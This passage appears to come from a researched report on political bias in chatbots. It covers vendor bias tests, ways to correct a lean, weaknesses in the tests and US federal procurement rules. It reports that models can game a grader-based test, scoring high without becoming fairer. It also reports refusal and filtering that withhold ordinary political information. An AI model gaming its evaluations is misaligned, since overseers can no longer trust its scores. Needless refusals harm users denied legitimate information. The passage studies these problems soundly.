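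Meta has been the most direct about which way models lean. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the types of training data available on the internet. This explanation fits what Ceron and colleagues found in the data for OLMo, but leaves out supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, which Meta controls. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of questions on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It also reported that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok.

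Meta's announcement did not include the questions or define a strong lean, so nobody could repeat the test. Anthropic's results seven months later were much less favourable, with a refusal rate of 9% as well as the low score for even-handedness. The two companies used different questions, and the choice of grader also affected the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5 replaced Claude as the grader. The two graders disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude's stricter grading seems right, because someone who asks for an essay and gets a polite acknowledgement has received less help than someone who gets the essay.

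### Four ways to correct a lean

A developer that finds a political lean can change the training, the written principles behind it, the system prompt or the filters around the model:

| Method | How soon it acts | What outsiders can see | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New preference data or scoring rubrics | When the company releases a newly trained version, often after weeks or months | Very little, unless the company publishes them | Raters or judge models add their own lean, or the model extends a rule to the wrong topics |
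| Written principles | Only when training or a prompt applies them | The full text, if the company publishes it | The model doesn't follow them, or judges interpret them differently |
| System prompt | Within minutes or hours | Sometimes the full text, though perhaps not every instruction | One sentence has unexpected effects, or other companies' products leave it out |
| Filters | Within hours or days | Blocked answers, but rarely the rules behind them | They block reasonable questions and leave the model's lean in place |

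Changing the system prompt is the obvious choice in an emergency because it is quick, as xAI showed when it removed its July instruction. The speed is also a risk, because a new instruction can affect the answers millions of users get before anyone has tested it on subjects such as climate. Training on new preference data takes longer, but it changes the model's weights, so the change carries over to every product that uses the model. If the training produces the wrong behavior, as may have happened with fossil fuels in 2022, the company has to retrain the model or compensate with a system prompt.

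Filters are the bluntest method. In 2024, Google restricted Gemini from answering many questions about elections. Such a block can treat both parties equally, but it withholds ordinary information about candidates. It can also hide a lean in the underlying model, as the refusals in the ChatGPT and Grok apps seem to have done in Convovo's test.

A company could show how much of a correction is in the model itself by testing the model with and without the system prompt. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports such a test for requests related to election misuse, and the model scored perfectly both ways. If the two scores for political even-handedness were far apart, developers would know they were relying on the prompt.

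### Weak points in the companies' tests

OpenAI varies the slant of the question, and Anthropic varies the side the user wants help with. Neither test systematically keeps the question the same and changes who asks it, as Törnberg and Schimmel did. A chatbot could pass Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for and against a carbon tax, but still tell Republicans that the tax is a bad idea and Democrats that it is a good one.

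OpenAI's charged questions cover part of this gap, since someone who writes about an invasion at the border has revealed much about their politics. OpenAI's stated standard also allows a model to mirror a user's tone but requires it to keep its reasoning, coverage and facts neutral. Anthropic concedes that its test covers only one short request at a time. It therefore can't detect a model that resists a user's views at first but adopts them later, or one that has learned those views from earlier conversations. Developers could easily add a stated party or an invented chat history to the existing questions.

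Both companies also use language models as graders, and some of these models graded their own answers. OpenAI used its reference answers to check the grader but reports no rate of agreement with people. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of verdicts about even-handedness and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. Anthropic concludes that its results do not depend strongly on the choice of grader.

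Agreement of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time, so the real graders closed only a little more than half of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Models trained on similar text and preference data may also share a lean, which could lead them to agree that an answer is fair when many conservatives, or many environmentalists, would call it unfair. Human judges disagree more partly because their politics differ, and a test of political fairness arguably should take those differences into account. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was working with outside groups, including the Foundation for American Innovation and The Future of Free Speech, on a broader review that covers political conversations.

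A model may also improve on a test without becoming fairer. OpenAI writes that it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models. If the same grader, or one like it, supplies the reward in training, a model can learn to give answers that the grader scores highly. Even a small model can quickly score near the top of such a test. Qwen rose to 98% on Anthropic's pairs after training on about 1,000 prompts.

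The last problem is false balance. Anthropic's grader checks whether both answers give similarly strong evidence, and some of the test requests are for research that supports a position. Suppose a user requests research showing that people cause global warming, and the mirror request is for research showing that they don't. An honest chatbot would have far more evidence to offer in the first answer, and could lose marks for not exaggerating the evidence in the second.

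Both companies have tried to prevent this in their definitions. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. These limits are sensible, but the grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and neither company includes factual accuracy in its headline score. Stray (2025) warns in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that accuracy would not be enough, since a machine can deceive people using only true statements.

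Anthropic has released its requests and grading instructions, so others could find out how much this matters. They could take the pairs of requests that a model failed, separate disputes about facts from disputes about values, and check whether one answer was weaker because the evidence for that side was weaker. If that explained many of the failures, a rise in the pass rate from 95% to 99% could mean that the model had become less accurate.

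## US federal purchasing rules on unbiased AI

Companies choose which tests of political bias to publish, but a large customer can ask for more. Since December 2025, US federal agencies have had to include political neutrality terms in new contracts for large language models. These terms cover only the models the government buys, but a developer that offers the same model to the public might change its answers for everyone to keep a federal contract.

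### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed the order behind these terms on 23 July 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agency heads to buy only language models that developers have built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking. A model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
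- Ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for such judgements or can readily find out about them.

A vendor can meet the last condition by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. It could therefore sell a model with a deliberate political judgement, as long as users could find out about that judgement.

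The word "intentionally" matters for preference tuning. A lean would be intentional if a company told its raters to mark down any argument for fossil fuels, but not if the raters happened to dislike such arguments or the lean came from the base model. The ban on manipulating answers doesn't include that word, but manipulation usually implies intent. A model with a lean that nobody chose may therefore comply with the order, even if the lean is as strong as a deliberate one.

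Trump gave three examples of the problem in the order, all about race or sex. An image generator had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and another model had refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements. A third had generated an answer saying that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order does not mention climate change.

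### Climate change in the AI Action Plan

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released the same month, recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, which helps organisations manage the risks of AI systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

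Deleting words from this framework could only indirectly affect what chatbots say about global warming. Some federal buyers require vendors to follow the framework, and those vendors might pay less attention to risks it no longer mentions. NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, in which SI stands for "super intelligence".

### What vendors must supply

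Trump gave the White House Office of Management and Budget 120 days to turn the order into guidance. Its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. The memorandum restated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI" (Vought, 2025).

The memo covers executive and military departments, independent agencies and wholly government-owned corporations. It applies to any language model they buy, including one built into a larger software product. It exempts national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply it there where practicable. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies should check free open-source models themselves before using them.

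Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor:

- An acceptable use policy, which explains what people may and may not do with the product.
- A model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test scores.
- Resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides.
- A way for users to send feedback about answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

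Large developers already publish most of the required minimum, so it is easy to meet, and it reveals little about a chatbot's political lean. A system card may include a score for even-handedness, but Vought did not require one.

An agency that needs more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can ask for more information. Vought's suggestions include system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. A company that resells another developer's model may also have to disclose its own fine-tuning, prompts and filters. Where practical, agencies should avoid requiring vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights.

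Vought did not mention preference data, reward models or rater instructions, but an agency could still ask for them because his suggestions are only examples. The rater instructions would be particularly useful, because they could show whether a developer had told its raters to favour one side.

Agencies should also make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, if an agency ends the contract after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor pays to remove the model from service. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and no later than before extending a contract.

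Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise, but the executive order has no expiry date.

### The Energy Department's contract clause

The Department of Energy applied the memo in an acquisition letter to its contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (8 May 2026). The letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function. Before asking for bids, the office that wants the system must assess its likely impact, including how much bias testing it needs. The letter leaves out management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, because the policy is difficult to apply to research.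 The department promised further guidance on these contracts.

The letter includes a contract clause that defines neutrality more broadly than Trump's order does. By default, the system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This wording covers the model's behavior regardless of what its developer intended, so a contractor could be in breach because of a bias that came from raters' preferences or pretraining text.

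Contractors must test for political or ideological bias, using "prompt pairs" (matching requests from opposing sides) where feasible. They must recheck compliance every year and give advance notice of changes likely to affect accuracy or neutrality. One phrase describes the tests as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who writes the questions.

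If the department finds a serious failure, it can notify the contractor in writing and set a deadline for correcting the failure at the contractor's expense. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or pursue termination. The clause also binds every subcontractor.

### A question about warming

Suppose a department buys a chatbot and an employee asks it what has caused most of the warming since 1950. The evidence points to human emissions, but Republicans are less likely than Democrats to accept this.

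The truth-seeking principle calls for a firm answer on whether humans are warming the climate. It requires a chatbot to admit uncertainty only where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Disagreement among voters does not make the scientific evidence contradictory. The chatbot could still give a range for the human contribution to warming without creating false balance.

That answer also seems to satisfy the neutrality principle in Trump's order, because a scientific finding does not become a partisan judgement when one party accepts it more readily. The Energy Department's clause is harder to satisfy, because doubt about the human cause of climate change is a "viewpoint" and a correct answer disadvantages it. The clause doesn't specify whether accuracy or neutrality takes priority, so a contracting officer would have to decide. The sensible reading is that accuracy governs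 questions of fact and neutrality governs questions of value.

The two principles conflict less if the employee asks whether to open more federal land to drilling. Under truth-seeking, the chatbot should give sound estimates of output, prices and emissions, and under neutrality it should leave the decision to the employee. The employee could also ask for the strongest argument for drilling, since the clause allows one-sided answers when a user explicitly requests a particular perspective. A chatbot that argued against drilling but refused to argue for it would probably fail a prompt-pair test.

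Prompt pairs about the cause of warming could penalise an accurate chatbot, as the companies' own paired tests could. The department could avoid this by using the pairs only for disputes about values, or by checking the two answers for accuracy before comparing them.

### Whose idea of neutrality?

Trump defended the order by arguing that people will increasingly rely on AI to learn and find information, so ideological agendas in a model can distort what they are told. He said the government should hesitate to regulate private products but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Any buyer can set standards for what it buys, and civil servants work for people of every party. Supporters also have some evidence from the audits, in which readers from both parties saw a left slant in many chatbots' answers. The order lets vendors comply through disclosure, which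 can help critics of any political persuasion.

Critics object that the government has not defined what it is prohibiting. The law firm Baker Botts raised this objection to a draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would let the agency test models for "unsolicited ideological content" using its own benchmarks, which it would not have to disclose. Baker Botts warned that without a standard, officials could treat ordinary tests for demographic bias as ideological content. An official could likewise object to an unrequested sentence about emissions in an answer on gas supply, even if it was useful context rather than advocacy.

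The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry group, told GSA that companies that only integrate or host other developers' models generally cannot guarantee that the models are neutral, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. These companies can change the system prompt or add a filter, but they usually can't repeat the developer's preference tuning.

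The most serious worry is that the government's own politics could become the standard for unbiased AI. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that the wording on ideological content could let officials label something ideological and then refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that even a duty to prioritise accuracy and objectivity leaves officials some room to pressure a vendor. An administration that favours drilling could treat a routine account of climate damage as ideological, and a later administration could treat a fair case for gas the same way.

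Publishing the test questions and scoring rules would reduce this risk, because outsiders could check whether the government was applying the same standard to both sides. But vendors could train their models on published questions, so the government could keep some questions secret and publish the scoring rules and a sample of the questions.

### Revisions and disputes in 2026

GSA changed its clause twice after its first draft in March:

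| Version | Effort required | Wording on politics |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | "Commercial efforts" | Bans manipulation in favour of dogmas, with DEI as the example, and bans intentional partisan judgements |
| June draft | Contractors must ensure compliance | Drops the DEI example and bans intentionally adding partisan judgements through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other settings |
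| Final clause | "Reasonable efforts" | Asks for accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, without the ban on partisan judgements |

The law firm Jenner & Block considered the June version stricter on bias because it dropped the "commercial efforts" qualifier. Another law firm, Venable (2026), reported that the June version also prohibited using fine-tuning to embed ideology. That ban would presumably have covered deliberate political choices in preference tuning.

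GSA removed most of this from the final clause, effective 19 October, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must still supply documents on the unbiased AI principles if asked, and report changes that materially increase bias within seven days. GSA also kept its right to test for unsolicited ideological content and to suspend a model at any time. But if GSA ends an order because of a contractor's failure, the contractor's liability for removal costs is now capped at 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

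Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts and told Will that they reflect how unworkable the requirement is, both technically and contractually, although GSA cannot set aside the executive order. The clause may change again, because GSA issued it as a temporary departure from its regulations and formal rulemaking will follow, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

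The Pentagon kept the language that GSA had mostly dropped. Its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, told buyers in a memo of 20 October that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and gave them templates to "document, solicit, and enforce" the principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the military's buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and GSA may therefore hold a vendor to different definitions of neutrality for the same model.

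The government's dispute with Anthropic, which is easy to confuse with these rules, was about permitted uses of Claude, not political bias. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that GSA's first draft followed the government's public break with the company. The dispute was still unresolved in September, when a Pentagon official said that Anthropic remained a designated supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

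However, GSA's first draft prohibited models from refusing government requests because of their vendors' discretionary policies. If a company's policy had caused a refusal like the one Epstein received in 2022, the rule would have forbidden it in a government chatbot, and no one would have had to decide whether the refusal was ideological.
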